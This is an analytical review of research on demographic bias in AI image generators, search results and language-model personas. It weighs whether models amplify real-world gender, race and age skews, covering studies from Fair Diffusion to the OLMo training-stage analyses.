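Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) made a rival comparison in *Fair Diffusion*, testing version 1.5 on about 150 jobs with the face prompt. They collected 1.83 million training images, chosen by how well the picture itself matched the prompt. The skew was larger in the generated images than in the training images for 56 per cent of the jobs, about the same for 22 per cent and smaller for 22 per cent. The median share of women also moved away from an even split, both among jobs that leaned towards men and among those that leaned towards women.

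Searching by picture can find images of engineers whose captions don't include the word "engineer". But the programs that match pictures with text are also biased. Friedrich and colleagues found that CLIP associates men with engineering and women with caregiving. If the search favoured stereotypical pictures, the training data would look more skewed than it is, which would hide some amplification. The search also included pictures whether or not their captions mentioned gender, so some of the amplification could come from the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues identified. We can't tell from the study which effect was larger.

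*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls the evidence from these two studies inconclusive and notes that searching captions for keywords may miss relevant images. The study avoided this problem by training generators without text, on labelled photographs of celebrities and clothes. These generators produce random new pictures in the style of their training set, so there is no prompt that could differ from a caption.

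The share of pictures with a clear-cut feature changed by less than one percentage point on average. For features that come in degrees, the share changed by at least 3.25 points for faces and 4.73 for clothes. The researchers attribute these larger changes partly to the program that labelled the pictures. When many pictures are close to the cut-off between two labels, a slight change in appearance can switch many of their labels.

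The small changes suggest that a generator doesn't have to distort the proportions in its data much. They don't show whether it exaggerates skews, because Zhang and colleagues measured the size of each change but not its direction, and most of the features were not demographic. Their generators also worked without guidance towards a prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mismatched captions from that of guidance.

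Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, accept that mismatched captions explain much of the amplification in Stable Diffusion but note that some remains. They tested whether the settings used to generate pictures could contribute. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over a number of steps. The user can change the number of steps and the guidance strength without retraining the model.

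The researchers first trained small models on images with a known skew. In one set of handwritten digits, 90 per cent of the images had the background colour assigned to their digit. When the model used few steps to generate an image, the colours matched less than 90 per cent of the time, and when it used many, they matched more often than that. Stronger guidance also increased the skew. The same trained model could therefore reduce or amplify the skew in its data, depending on the settings.

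Roos and colleagues then prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer". As they increased the number of steps, men's share rose from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent, so the share of women fell by about three-quarters. The skew kept growing after a score for image quality had stopped improving. They didn't calculate the share of women among lawyers in the training images, so the test shows that the settings affect the skew, but not whether any of the results were more skewed than the training images.

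The results of Girrbach and colleagues are also consistent with some amplification. Their straight-line fit leaves more than a third of the variation in Stable Diffusion's gender bias unexplained, and curved fits explain only one to three percentage points more. The researchers suggest that the rest could come from indirect associations between words, more complex effects of the data, or amplification. Some of it may also come from a mismatch between their baseline, which includes captions that mention gender, and their prompts, such as "A picture of a sailor", which don't.

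Generated pictures may also become training data for later models. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced 20 to 100 per cent of a collection of about 2.8 million photographs with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (*Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*). They trained new versions of CLIP on the resulting datasets and ran similar tests with captioning models. Bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone rose on some measures and fell on others. The researchers suggest that the original photographs may already have contained similar biases, and that blurred faces in the generated images may have made demographic features harder to learn.

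The prompts may also explain the result. Chen and colleagues generated each replacement from the original photograph's caption, and Seshadri and colleagues found very little amplification when images were generated this way. If people mostly publish images made from short prompts that don't specify gender, the pictures available for training future models could be considerably more skewed than those in this experiment.

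## Online images, résumés written by ChatGPT, and what viewers come to believe

Skewed pictures can influence people as well as later models. Researchers began testing the effect on people with image search, years before image generators could produce realistic pictures of workers. Their experiments suggest that skewed pictures shift people's beliefs about jobs slightly toward the skew. But an accurate set of pictures of a male-dominated job also shows mostly men, so it is hard to tell whether exaggeration adds much to the effect.

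### Image results for 45 occupations

For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations in July 2013. Three paid online workers labelled the gender of the people in each picture. The researchers dropped occupations whose pictures were hard to label, such as firefighter, because many pictures were dark silhouettes, and hairdresser, because the pictures often included the client. The remaining 45 occupations had a spread of gender ratios similar to that of all 535 occupations in the BLS figures.

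The researchers tested whether the pictures exaggerated the workforce's gender skew and whether they shifted towards one gender overall. For the first test, they compared two curves relating women's share of the pictures to their share of the workforce. The S-shaped curve, in which the pictures are further from an even split than the workforce is, fitted better, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The evidence for a shift towards men was stronger. For an occupation with 50 per cent women, the statistical model predicts about 45 per cent women in the pictures, with a 95 per cent interval from 39 to 48.

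The two effects add up in jobs held mostly by men but roughly cancel out in jobs held mostly by women, where women's share of the pictures was close to their share of the workers. Later audits of image generators also found the clearest exaggeration in male-dominated jobs, though most generated images were far more skewed than the search results.

Counting women doesn't capture how the pictures portray them. Many of the female construction workers in the results, for example, were sexualized caricatures. When people rated the top pictures of men and women for each job, those showing the job's majority gender scored slightly higher for looking professional and lower for looking inappropriate. Kay and colleagues couldn't tell whether the pictures of the minority gender were worse or the raters were biased against people who didn't fit the stereotype.

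### Which pictures people choose

Kay and colleagues then showed participants sets of eight pictures, with varying numbers of women, and asked them to choose one picture to illustrate the job in a business presentation. Participants were more likely to choose a picture if its gender matched the job's majority, even after accounting for how professional and attractive the person looked. They also gave higher ratings to sets that were skewed toward the job's majority gender. Neither gender had an overall advantage.

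Such choices could strengthen a skew even without an algorithm, because a picture chosen for a website may later appear in search results and training data. A summary of *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* gives similar evidence for generated content. People made fewer biased choices when the content on offer was less stereotypical, but awareness of the stereotypes did not stop them from choosing those that seemed harmless.

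### A small change in people's estimates

In the last of their four studies, Kay and colleagues asked participants what percentage of workers in various jobs were women. Two weeks later, participants saw a manipulated set of pictures for each job, chose one, and immediately estimated the percentage again.

The real shares in the labour statistics accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in people's first estimates (R² = 0.72). People therefore had a good idea of which jobs women do, though they may still have exaggerated the skews.

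The second estimates depended mainly on the first, but the pictures also had a statistically significant effect. In the regression, women's share of the pictures had a weight of 0.07. The paper describes this as shifting estimates by about 7 per cent on average, but a shift of seven percentage points would require replacing a set of eight men with a set of eight women. For a job with 20 per cent women, pictures with 10 per cent women would lower the estimate by only 0.7 percentage points compared with accurate pictures.

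The estimate is also imprecise. The standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 12 points for the change from all men to all women. And because participants answered straight after seeing the pictures, the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Kay and colleagues suggest that small effects could add up over time, citing cultivation theory, which holds that years of watching television shape people's beliefs about the world. This is plausible because people see pictures of workers every day, but the effects could also fade between searches.

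The researchers describe three options for a search engine but don't recommend one. The engine could keep or increase the exaggeration, match the workforce, or show women and men equally often. In *Who's a CEO?* (2015), the University of Washington's press release about the study, Munson hoped designers would at least make the choice consciously.

### Google Images compared with text, opinion and the workforce

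Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 categories of people, including occupations and roles such as "neighbour" and "friend". They ran the searches in August 2020 and paid 6,392 people to label the gender of the faces. They scored each category from −1 (all faces female) to 1 (all male), so a difference of 0.1 equals five percentage points in the share of male faces.

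For the comparison with text, the researchers used a program trained on more than 100 billion words from Google News to learn which words tend to occur together. They scored each category by whether the program placed it closer to words such as "she" and "woman" or to words such as "he" and "man". Images and text often leaned towards the same gender for a given category, with a correlation of 0.5, but the images were more skewed in both directions. The images also leaned further towards men on average, at 0.14 compared with 0.03 for text.

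The size of these differences is hard to interpret, however, because the text scores aren't counts of people. The original scores ran from −0.42 for "chairwoman" to 0.33 for "guy", and the researchers stretched them to run from −1 to 1. They report similar results with other ways of rescaling, but a score of zero still doesn't mean that half the people in the news stories were women.

Labour statistics are a better baseline because they count people. Across 685 occupations, the average score was 0.15 for the images (57.5 per cent men) and 0.08 for the BLS figures (54 per cent men). Men's share was therefore about 3.5 percentage points higher in the images, but this average can't show whether the images also exaggerated female majorities. So the claim that images "amplify" bias in both directions rests mainly on the comparison with text.

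The images were close to public opinion. The researchers asked 2,500 people which gender they most expected in each category. On the same scale, the images leaned only 0.025 further towards men than the answers did.

### Searching for pictures or for text

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether searching for pictures changes people's beliefs. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 people in the United States, 423 of whom completed the task. Each participant searched for 22 occupations drawn at random from a list of 54, including astronaut and dressmaker. One group uploaded a picture of each occupation from Google Images, and another uploaded a description from Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they most associated with an occupation, again from −1 to 1.

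The uploaded pictures were on average 0.42 more gendered than the uploaded texts, which could leave gender open. The ratings differed much less, with associations in the image group 0.06 stronger than in either of the other groups, which were almost identical. That is three percentage points if the ratings are read as shares of men and women. The paper's example, the occupation "model", is far from typical, because its average rating was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group, a difference of 0.30.

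The researchers measured how strong people's associations were, not how accurate they were. About 87 per cent of nurses are women, which would be −0.74 on this scale. A participant whose rating for nurses moved from −0.5 to −0.6 would count as more biased, even though the new rating would be closer to the actual workforce figure.

Participants rated each job just after uploading the picture, so the researchers looked for a more lasting effect by giving them an implicit association test at the end of the session and again three days later. In this test, people sort words into groups as fast as they can, and those who are quicker when "male" shares a key with "science" and "female" with "liberal arts" get a higher score. At the end of the session, the image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group, which was a significant difference, and 0.05 higher than the text group, which was not.

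Three days later, only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. This is the study's only evidence of a lasting effect, and it concerns a general link between men and science, not beliefs about the 54 jobs. Psychologists disagree about how reliable the test is. Guilbeault and colleagues treat these results as suggestive and rely mainly on the ratings, where they had found the same effect in an earlier version of the experiment.

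### Women as the younger sex

In a second large study, three of the same researchers examined women's apparent age instead of their number. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men in every collection. In the Google pictures from the 2024 study, the average difference was about a third of an age band, on a seven-band scale with bands such as 25 to 34 and 35 to 54.

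The researchers could calculate celebrities' real ages from their dates of birth and the dates of the photographs. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in the IMDb pictures and 3.3 years younger in the Wikipedia ones. Since these ages are real, the gap may accurately reflect an entertainment industry that favours younger women, as the researchers suggest.

The same pattern appeared in text. In GPT-2 Large, a bigger version of the model that Kirk and colleagues tested, categories associated with men were also associated with older people (correlation 0.87). Eight other language models, including GPT-4, showed similar patterns.

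They then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write résumés for applicants to 54 jobs. They used 16 female and 16 male names, chosen to be similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age, and requested 20 résumés for each name and job, or 34,560 in total. On average, the résumés for women showed applicants who were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 fewer years of experience than those in the résumés for men. When the model chose the applicant's gender itself, the age gap was 1.3 years.

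In a separate step, ChatGPT scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, and age helped men more than women. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men, but older men received the highest scores. Each additional year of age was worth only about 0.04 points more to a man than to a woman, or 1.2 points over 30 years. A one-point gap could still decide who gets an interview if an employer ranks many similar applicants by score. ChatGPT was scoring résumés it had written, so the test doesn't show how it would score those of real applicants.

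### Is an invented age gap amplification?

Guilbeault and colleagues report no systematic age difference between women and men in the US workforce. If so, there is no skew to amplify, and a model that portrays women as younger than men in every job has introduced a uniform shift. "Distortion", the word in the paper's title, describes this better than "amplification", which the paper also uses.

The detailed comparison with labour statistics, which covers five broad industries from 2019 to 2023, is more mixed. In sales, services, and production and transportation, women were older than men in every year, but the Google images showed men as older, reversing the real gap. In natural resources and construction, women were older in two of the years. Management seems to be the only industry in which men were older in every year, and the gap was larger in the images, so "amplification" clearly fits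 only there.

This baseline is too coarse to settle the question for the résumés, because the researchers had no official figures for the ages of women and men within each occupation. If a profession admitted few women until recently, its women may be younger than its men, even though women and men have the same average age across the whole workforce. A gap of 1.6 years could therefore be accurate for some of the 54 jobs, too small for others and baseless for the rest.

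The paper also says that Google and ChatGPT amplify the bias in online media, which seems to mean that they spread it. In a similar comment reported by Nature Asia, Ana Macanovic wrote that AI models actively reproduce skewed perceptions of age and gender rather than merely inheriting them. But the study can't show that ChatGPT amplifies the age gap in its training text, because it doesn't measure that gap and the gap in the résumés on the same scale.

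### Beliefs about age and hiring

In the 2025 study, 459 people completed another search experiment. One group searched for pictures of occupations, uploaded one picture per occupation and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for pictures of unrelated things before making the same estimates.

For the same occupation, people who uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. Comparisons with the control group suggest a smaller gap of 2.4 years, because estimates were 1.75 years lower than the control group's after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after a picture of a man. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

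The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, but participants chose their own pictures. Someone who already thought of a job as one for young women might have looked for a picture of a young woman, so the gap in age estimates between people who uploaded pictures of women and those who uploaded pictures of men may partly reflect what they already believed. The control group had a similar gap without seeing any pictures of jobs, since people who thought a job was mostly done by women estimated the average age of its workers to be 2.15 years lower. The gap was 0.84 years larger in the image group, and that difference is a better indication of what the pictures contributed.

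The abstract also claims that the search amplified bias in hiring preferences. The main evidence is that people recommended hiring younger workers for jobs they associated with women, with a correlation of 0.58. But these people were in the control group, so the correlation shows a preference that existed without the pictures.

### Responses to generated images

People may respond differently to images they know came from an AI model. In *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) examine both bias in generated portraits and people's responses to it. They note that people tend to consider AI rather objective, which could make a skewed set of generated portraits more convincing than the same portraits from another source.

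In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues had 1,881 people across three studies take part in a simulated exchange with an image generator. They conclude that biased output can affect people's implicit bias. The researchers controlled the output, so participants couldn't pick pictures that matched their existing beliefs, as they could in the Google experiments. But implicit bias, like the strength of an association, doesn't measure whether someone's idea of the workforce has become less accurate.

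### Exaggerated pictures and accurate ones

The experiments by Kay and colleagues and by Guilbeault and colleagues don't separate the effect of an exaggerated portrayal from that of an accurate but skewed one. In the 2024 experiment, only the image group saw pictures of workers, and no group saw pictures that matched the labour statistics. The 2025 experiment has the same limitation.

Kay and colleagues came closest. Some of their picture sets matched women's share in the BLS figures, while others matched the Google results, reversed one of these shares, or showed only men, only women or equal numbers. But the researchers report a single effect for all the sets combined. Each set had eight pictures, so women's share could change only in steps of 12.5 percentage points, and for many jobs the BLS set and the Google set probably contained the same number of women.

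Their regression gives a rough answer if each additional woman in the pictures has the same effect. For a job in which 20 per cent of workers are women, accurate pictures would lower viewers' estimate of women's share by 2.1 points compared with a balanced set, and pictures with 10 per cent women would lower it by 2.8. Three-quarters of the effect would then come from the real skew and would remain if the exaggeration were removed, which bears on whether it is already wrong for pictures to reflect a real skew. But the calculation assumes that viewers respond to exaggerated and accurate pictures in the same way, which the experiment didn't test.

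A direct test would assign people to see either accurate or exaggerated pictures, then compare their estimates with the labour statistics. The difference might be very hard to detect. If each person gave one estimate for a job, and those estimates had a standard deviation of 15 points, a study would need roughly 7,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 points. Asking each person about many jobs, before and after seeing the pictures, would reduce that number considerably. So would showing the pictures repeatedly over several weeks, if their effects add up.

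## Invented workers from four language models

Guilbeault and colleagues chose the names for most of the résumés that ChatGPT generated. Other audits give a language model only a job and have it invent the person.

The largest audit of this kind is *Generating the Modal Worker*. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) released an early version as *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* and presented the final one in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. They tested GPT-4 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 from Google, DeepSeek V3.1 from China and Mistral Medium from France. They gave each model the prompt "Generate a profile for:", followed by a job and "in the United States". Each profile, or persona, had seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. Designers use such personas to represent typical users of a product.

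The study covers 41 jobs, chosen to match earlier audits such as the one by Kay and colleagues. The researchers collected 10,000 personas per job from three of the models and 1,000 per job from DeepSeek. They report a total of over 1.5 million, but these numbers add up to about 1.27 million. They made each request in a separate conversation so a model couldn't balance one persona against the last.

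### Separating the shift from the exaggeration

The first of the study's two tools is a regression that fits a curve through all 41 jobs. It relates women's share of the personas to their share in the BLS figures:

log odds of women among the personas = α + β × (BLS share − 0.36)

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of women to men. They are 0 for an even split and negative when women are the minority. In the median job, 36 per cent of workers are women, so α gives the model's share of women for such a job. The shift is the difference between that share and 36 per cent. The slope, β, measures how quickly the model's share rises as the real share does. By a rough calculation, a model that matched the BLS figures exactly would have a slope of about 5, and a steeper slope means that the model exaggerates the real skew.

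Take software developers, 20 per cent of whom are women. GPT-4 has an α of −0.13 and a slope of 14.9. At the median job, its curve gives 47 per cent women instead of 36, a shift of 11 points. The same change in log odds would raise women's share of software developers from 20 to 28 per cent if nothing else changed. But the steep slope pulls the other way:

−0.13 + 14.9 × (0.20 − 0.36) ≈ −2.5

That corresponds to about 7 per cent women. For a job like this, the exaggeration outweighs the shift.

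The researchers' main results come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to jobs that would otherwise have a large influence on the curve. Their appendix also has the coefficients of an ordinary regression. The table shows the percentage of women that each curve implies:

| Model and regression | Job with 20% women | Job with 36% women | Job with 50% women | Job with 80% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
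| GPT-4, robust | 7 | 47 | 88 | 100 |
| GPT-4, ordinary | 15 | 47 | 78 | 99 |
| DeepSeek, robust | 1 | 44 | 97 | 100 |
| DeepSeek, ordinary | 12 | 46 | 81 | 99 |
| Mistral, robust | 3 | 43 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral, ordinary | 16 | 46 | 77 | 98 |
| Gemini, robust | 12 | 28 | 51 | 89 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 22 | 37 | 53 | 82 |

GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral exaggerate the skew at both ends, whichever regression we use. Gemini exaggerates it moderately in the robust regression, but its curve in the ordinary regression almost matches the workforce.

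The early version of the paper says that the models raise women's share "with minimal stereotyping", which is hard to reconcile with these curves. Its summary measure of exaggeration, the "slope deviation", is only 0.17 to 0.19 for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral. The paper gives no formula for it, but the values are consistent with the average slope of the curve minus 1, where the slope is the rise in women's share of the personas for each point of BLS share. Such a measure can't go much higher for gender, because women's share of the personas can rise by at most 100 points between the most male job and the most female one, and their share of the workforce rises by more than 80.

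### Measuring uniformity

The second tool measures how alike the personas for one job are. It consists of the share of the most common group and the entropy, which is highest when all groups are equally common and zero when everyone belongs to the same one. In bits, the usual unit, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is each group's share. For gender, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit. A job in which 99 per cent of the personas are men, or 99 per cent are women, has an entropy of 0.08 bits.

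Women make up 85 per cent of Gemini's software developers, while most real ones are men. Entropy makes Gemini's developers look only slightly more uniform than real ones, at 0.61 bits against 0.72, because it doesn't depend on which gender is in the majority. The regression doesn't show the reversal either. For a job like this, Gemini's robust curve implies 12 per cent women and its ordinary curve 22 per cent. A curve can fit the general pattern well even when some jobs are far from it, so reversals have to be counted job by job.

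### Nearly everyone in a job has the same gender

In the median job, one gender accounts for 99 to 100 per cent of the personas from GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, and 89 per cent of those from Gemini. The researchers used the default temperature, so they didn't cause this uniformity by restricting the models to their most likely answers.

In some jobs near the median, GPT-4 makes nearly all the workers women, and in others nearly all men. Its curve runs between the two, so the 47 per cent at the median job isn't GPT-4's typical share of women in such jobs.

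The personas for a job usually have the same majority gender as its real workers, but 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model reverse it, 20 of them towards women. Women gained most in professions such as engineer, software developer, biologist and author, and men in manual jobs such as truck driver, construction worker and electrician. Neither exaggeration of real skews nor a uniform shift towards women can explain both the extra female engineers and the extra male truck drivers. The split seems to follow the status of the job as well as its real gender ratio. Image generators made the opposite error for engineers, nearly all of whom looked like men.

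The models didn't exaggerate the difference in pay. In the BLS data, men earn about $7,000 a year more than women in the median job. In the personas, the median difference was zero for all four models, though this figure excludes jobs whose personas were all one gender.

### Did the models add women overall?

A robust regression that pools the four models puts women's share at the median job 6 points below the BLS figure. But when the researchers fitted each model separately, women's share was 7 to 11 points above the BLS figure for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, and 8 points below it for Gemini. These four shifts average about +5 points, and the paper also reports that women were modestly overrepresented on average across the jobs.

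The choice of regression probably explains much of the conflict. The robust regression may give less weight to jobs such as software developer, where Gemini added far more women than its curve predicts, and so lower the curve. In the ordinary regression, Gemini's shift is about +1 instead of −8, while the other three models are at about +10. The pooled figure of −6 is therefore a poor summary and does not show that the models leave out women.

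The direction is also easy to misread, because all four values of α are negative. A negative α means only that women are less than half of the personas at the median job, where they are 36 per cent of real workers. A caption in the early version says that GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral underrepresent women, but the table below it shows the opposite.

The significance tests have a similar problem, because they compare α with zero, the value for 50 per cent women, rather than with the value for 36 per cent. The robust regression's standard errors are also tiny, as if each of the thousands of personas were separate evidence about a pattern across only 41 jobs. With the ordinary regression's standard errors and the right comparison, none of the four shifts is statistically significant, though GPT-4's is close. The evidence that GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral exaggerate is much stronger, since their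 slopes in the ordinary regression are about twice what exact reflection would give.

### Hispanic housekeepers and missing Black workers

The errors for race were larger. Averaged over jobs and models, the models overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 percentage points and Asian workers by 12 compared with BLS figures. They underrepresented White workers by 31 points and Black workers by 9.

Part of the White shortfall exists because Hispanic workers can also count as White in the BLS figures, whereas fewer than 1 per cent of the personas had more than one label. The overlap in the BLS figures is at least 10 points in the jobs studied, so it could account for a third or more of the 31-point shortfall.

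All four models made nearly all housekeepers Hispanic, exaggerating a real concentration, since about half of housekeepers in the workforce are Hispanic. In other jobs, a minority group replaced the majority. The Hispanic share of Mistral's nurses was 90 percentage points above the BLS figure, so at most a tenth of real nurses can be Hispanic. Mistral also overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 points.

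Such extremes distort the averages. Asian workers were overrepresented by an average of 12 points, but their share in the median job was 3 to 4 points too low in the output of GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral. These models concentrated Asian workers in a few jobs and produced very few in most others.

Black workers are about 11 per cent of the workforce at the median job. The robust curves give 0.2 to 0.3 per cent for GPT-4 and Gemini and practically zero for DeepSeek and Mistral. The ordinary regressions give at most about 2 per cent, so both methods show that the models underrepresent Black workers. For women, the direction of the error depended on the method.

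Subtracting the skews would count this as amplification, because zero is further below half than 11 per cent is. But it would count any loss of Black workers from a job in which they are a minority as amplification. Exaggeration should widen the differences between jobs, removing Black workers where they are rare and adding them where they are common. But Black workers almost vanished from jobs in which their real shares differed widely. Even for a job in which 20 per cent of workers are Black, GPT-4's robust curve gives only 3 per cent. By Van der Linden and colleagues' regression, this counts as a reduction in stereotyping because it makes most jobs more alike, but they rightly describe it as near-erasure.

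The exceptions were a few stereotyped roles, including security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's output. GPT-4's curve rises from 3 per cent where the real Black share is 20 per cent to about 45 per cent where the real share is 30. The model may therefore exaggerate the Black share in the few jobs where that share is highest, but there is little data on those jobs. When the researchers dropped the jobs with the highest and lowest Black shares, the slopes for DeepSeek and Mistral were no longer statistically significant.

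*Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases* also found that minority characters were often missing. It analysed 500,000 answers that five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave to open-ended prompts. The models were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to omit characters of minority race, gender or sexual orientation, or to give them subordinate roles.

### One prompt and four ageing models

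Van der Linden and colleagues used a single prompt, and they warn that even a small change in wording can alter the results considerably. The four models gave similar results, which are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model, but the prompt could have affected all four. The format might matter too. If a model fills in the fields in order, it writes the name before the gender, so reusing a few names could make all the workers in a job the same gender.

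The models are also dated. GPT-4 first appeared in 2023, and OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have all released successors to the versions tested. We can't assume the results apply to the newer models, especially as the four tested differed so much from one another. GPT-4 and Gemini are both American, and both got a C in a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. DeepSeek got an F, but its gender results were closer to GPT-4's than Gemini's were.

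In an informal test outside the main study, the researchers asked xAI's Grok 4 for a persona. Grok looked up demographic figures online and wrote a short program to pick the gender and race at random in those proportions. The program avoids modal output because it can draw from a distribution even if the model would nearly always give the same answer. The names were still stereotyped, such as "Jamal Washington" for a Black man.

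### Other personas and stories

Audits that used different prompts also found many women among the invented workers. In stories that Chen and colleagues collected from ten models, men made up less than 20 per cent of the characters in the median job for every model, compared with 47 per cent of workers in the median job in their BLS figures. This is close to the persona curves for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, which imply that a balanced job becomes 77 to 97 per cent women. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-generated animal stories, reports that Spillner found women overrepresented in ChatGPT's stories about women's jobs and some men's jobs.

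Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the increase in women, but *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* found that before post-training, a model can already overrepresent women in nearly all of 84 jobs.

Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, found that women outnumbered men across occupations in personas and biographies generated by language models. The wording used to describe women and men still differed significantly, and many of the differences matched stereotypes.

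Models don't always add women. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models invent people from answers to personality tests, with no job in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced more women, while two Llama models produced more men. GPT-4o made 29 per cent of its people non-binary.

*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a difference of about 2 per cent between women and men in stories about 25 jobs, but more than 10 per cent between ethnic groups. After the researchers applied their method for reducing bias, Claude wrote 12 stories about women and 12 about men for 21 of the 25 jobs. Coin tosses would give a 12–12 split only 16 per cent of the time, so Claude was probably balancing the stories against one another. Van der Linden and colleagues used separate conversations, which prevented this balancing and may be one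 reason their personas were so much more uniform.

Models can also give nearly everyone in a group the same trait when the trait is political views rather than gender or race. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's gender, race or age and asked for a profile that included political views. When a first name indicated the gender, GPT-4o mini made 99.8 per cent of the men and all of the women liberal. The reported effect sizes imply real figures of roughly 26 per cent for men and 39 per cent for women. Llama 3.1 70B also made nearly everyone liberal, except people described as Baby Boomers, all of whom it made conservative.

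## One language model followed through its training

OpenAI and Google have not released the training data for GPT-4 and Gemini, or the models as they were before post-training. Outside researchers can count how many of the characters a model invents for each job are women, but they can't tell which stage of training caused the skew. Chen and colleagues suspected post-training because GPT-4o's characters were mostly women, while GPT-2's were mostly men. But GPT-2 is also older, far smaller and trained on different text, and any of these differences could explain the contrast.

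The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, allow a better test because the institute releases the text used in each stage of training and a copy of the model saved at the end of it. Researchers can therefore compare a model with its earlier versions and with the data it learned from. Two teams have done this with different OLMo models, and both found that women made up a larger share of the workers in a model's texts after post-training. The post-training data don't obviously explain the increase in either case.

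### The first OLMo and its training data

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) studied the first OLMo with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The model had learned from 2.46 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) of a text collection called Dolma. For each of 220 jobs, the researchers took a sample of 100,000 documents and counted how often the job title appeared in the same sentence as male words, such as "he" and "father", or female words. Only 28 of the jobs appeared more often with female words.

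The researchers then had three versions of OLMo write about each job. The base model had learned only from Dolma. The second version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses to requests. The third had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour whichever of two answers to the same request was marked as better. Each version produced about a million texts, and the researchers kept those that contained words for only one gender.

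| Source | Average skew (percentage points) | Average change in women's share from Dolma (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 25 | – |
| Base model | 35 | −8.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 21 | +10.5 |
| After preference optimisation | 25 | +27.1 |

The base model's average skew was 10 points larger than that of its training data. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model amplified the bias, but most of the increase looks like a uniform shift towards men. Women's share fell in 21 of the researchers' 22 job sectors. In personal care and service, where Dolma leans slightly towards women, the skew shrank from 8 points to 2, whereas exaggeration would have enlarged it. Such a shift looks like amplification here, as it did for the objects in COCO, because nearly all the jobs already lean towards men.

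Some of the 10 points may also come from how the researchers counted. They describe discarding generated texts that mention both genders, but they don't describe doing the same for sentences in Dolma. If the Dolma counts include sentences such as "the nurse told him that she was leaving", that alone will make the data look more balanced than the output.

Post-training moved the model the other way, raising women's share in its texts. The average skew shrank as that share approached half, then grew as it passed half in many jobs, and ended at the same level as in Dolma. In architecture and engineering, women's share was about 19 per cent in Dolma and about 70 per cent in the final version's texts, a reversal like those of some commercial models. The increase was much smaller in manual work, at 10 points in construction and 7 in installation and repair.

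Women's share of the middle version's architects and engineers was within a percentage point of 50 per cent by one of the paper's measures, but only about 40 per cent by another. The first measure counts gendered words and the second counts texts, which may be why they differ.

The base model also received different prompts from the other two. It continued phrases such as "On a typical day, the carpenter", while the post-trained versions received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a carpenter". A description of a specific person usually needs a name and a gender, but the continuation of a phrase may not. The change from the base model to the second version may therefore reflect the wording as well as fine-tuning. The second and third versions received identical prompts, so the further rise of about 17 points between them is much better evidence that preference optimisation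 increased the share of women.

It isn't obvious why it did. In the fine-tuning data, 61 per cent of gendered words were male. The preference data also leaned towards men, but the gender imbalance averaged 12.8 per cent in the preferred answers and 20.4 per cent in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers pushed the model away from male stereotypes. This could happen even though the preferred answers contain more men than women, because preference optimisation trains on the difference between two answers and can push the model past the gender ratio of the preferred ones. They didn't test this explanation by retraining the model on altered preference data.

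### Four versions of OLMo 3

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, by Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, follows the newer OLMo 3, again with seven billion parameters, through four versions. *Olmo 3*, by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), describes how the institute trained the model. The base model learned to predict the next token in a collection of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then went through two shorter rounds of training on more specialised text. Supervised fine-tuning then used about 2.15 million requests with model responses. Preference optimisation used pairs of better and worse answers to about 260,000 requests. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers.

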